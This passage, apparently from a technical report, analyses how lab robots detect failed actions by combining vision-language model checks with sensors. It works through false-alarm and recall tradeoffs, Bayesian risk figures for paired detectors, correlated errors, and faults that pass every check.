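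After a failed dispense, the software waits 4 seconds for the pictures and about 5.5 seconds for the model. The robot then stops at the next break in its program. The full delay averaged 13.27 seconds over nine paused runs. This was short enough in the demonstrations, where the robot discarded the tip after each well. If it had used the same tip for several wells, it could have contaminated the next well before stopping.

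The model is projected to cost $1.63 per 96-well plate if the small detector passes it 15.7% of the wells, compared with $10.33 if it checks every well. The saving depends on how many wells look unusual. At the 60% false-alarm rate in the recorded test, a plate of normal wells would cost about $6.20.

### When the second check removes real alarms

BioMARS, a two-armed robot for growing cells, has a similar arrangement (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A fast image-recognition network compares pictures of key moments with stored examples. When it raises an alarm, a vision-language model compares the picture with an ideal one and with the name of the action, such as "attach pipette tip". The robot pauses only if the model confirms the alarm.

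The second check reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 1.4%. Qiu and colleagues present this as an improvement, but their other figures imply a cost. The fast network caught 94.0% of faults. With the second check, precision was 95.7% and F1 was 80.7%, from which recall follows:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.807 × 0.957 / (1.914 − 0.807) = 0.70

If these figures describe the two stages together, the share of missed faults rose from 6% to 30%. The model rejected most of the false alarms but also about a quarter of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy fell from about 0.93 to 0.84.

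That may be a good tradeoff if a pause ruins an experiment and a missed fault wastes only one dish, but not if a missed fault spoils weeks of work. Sentinel uses the opposite rule and raises an alarm if either of its detectors does. A team could also pause the robot when both detectors raise an alarm and ask a person to look when only one does.

### Combining a camera and a sensor

Take a robot that fails 5% of its attempts, and a camera monitor that correctly labels 77% of failures and 77% of successes, in line with the best average in FailBench. After the monitor reports "fine", the chance of failure is 1.5%. Now add a sensor, such as a pressure gauge, that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes. These sensor figures are assumptions, not measurements. If the sensor's errors are independent of the camera monitor's, then after "fine" from both

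odds of failure = (5/95) × (0.23/0.77) × (0.10/0.95) = 0.0017

The chance of failure is therefore about 0.2%. The same calculation for 100,000 attempts gives all four combinations.

| Camera monitor | Sensor | Attempts | Chance that the attempt failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fine | 69,608 | 0.2% |
| Fault | Fine | 21,143 | 1.8% |
| Fine | Fault | 4,693 | 22% |
| Fault | Fault | 4,558 | 76% |

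The sensor accounts for most of the reduction in risk. A "fine" from the sensor alone would leave a 0.55% chance of failure, and 91% of attempts would pass. Requiring "fine" from both the sensor and the camera report would lower the risk further, but only 70% of attempts would pass, and a person or another check would have to deal with the remaining 30%. When the two disagree, the sensor should get more weight because its errors are rarer.

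These results assume that the camera monitor's errors are independent of the sensor's. Of the 5,000 failures, the camera monitor misses 1,150 and the sensor misses 500. If the errors are independent, both miss 115. But if the same conditions cause errors in both, all 500 of the sensor's misses could be among the camera monitor's 1,150. The chance of failure after two "fine" reports would then be 0.7%, about four times as high as with independent errors. It would also be higher than after "fine" from the sensor alone, because the camera monitor would catch none of the failures the sensor missed, while its false alarms would remove good attempts from the group the sensor passed.

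Two checks often miss an error for the same reason. Both stages of AEGIS receive the same four pictures, so neither would detect an air bubble too small for the camera to resolve. A peg that stops a millimetre short of its final position may look right in the picture and leave the joint readings almost normal. Asking a second vision-language model about the same frames adds less than using an instrument that measures something else, because both models lack any information the frames don't show.

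A team can measure the overlap by collecting failures that the camera monitor missed and counting how many the sensor missed too. The sensor would miss about 10% of them if the errors were independent and about 43% if they overlapped completely. In this example, the camera monitor misses a failure in 1.15% of attempts, so collecting 20 such cases would take about 1,700 attempts. Staging failures is faster, but staged failures may be easier to detect than natural ones.

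### Faults that can pass every check

Some faults leave no trace in the evidence. On the pump bench, the coupling between the shaft and the part that pushes the water could break inside the housing. The white mark would keep turning, and a vision-language model would correctly report that. Giving the model an empty context or adding a sensor on the motor shaft would not reveal the fault. A flow meter in the tubing would catch the fault because it measures the result the user wants. If the meter shows no flow, the camera may still help explain why, such as by showing that a tube has come off.

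If the user's program is itself wrong and moves the water to the wrong beaker, the pump still runs normally and every sensor confirms it. The VLM-DEWM database would record the step as carried out correctly. To catch such errors, a separate stage of AEGIS has a language model check the program before the run against 22 written rules, such as using a fresh pipette tip between a sample and a control. All five language models that Setty and colleagues tested found all 13 planted errors. They also found a real error in two tutorial programs that the team had counted as correct. This stage covers only mistakes that someone has written a rule for.

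A miscalibrated sensor can be wrong every time. If a flow meter reads 5 millilitres a minute when nothing is flowing, and the software treats anything above 2 as running, the software will report a stalled pump as running however many readings it takes. A short test with the pump switched off would reveal the error. AEGIS has a similar weakness because it assumes the first six wells of each run are normal. It can tolerate one bad well among them, but several would shift the range it treats as normal.

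A frozen feed affects the methods differently. After a robot action, OmniAct's monitor would receive identical pictures and should report that nothing had moved, which would at least prompt another attempt. With a pump that should keep running, a database would store an old picture as a new observation unless the frame carried its capture time and the software rejected frames more than a few seconds old. Flow meter readings also need timestamps and an age limit, because a stored value of 20 millilitres a minute looks the same whether the meter measured it just now or before the stall.
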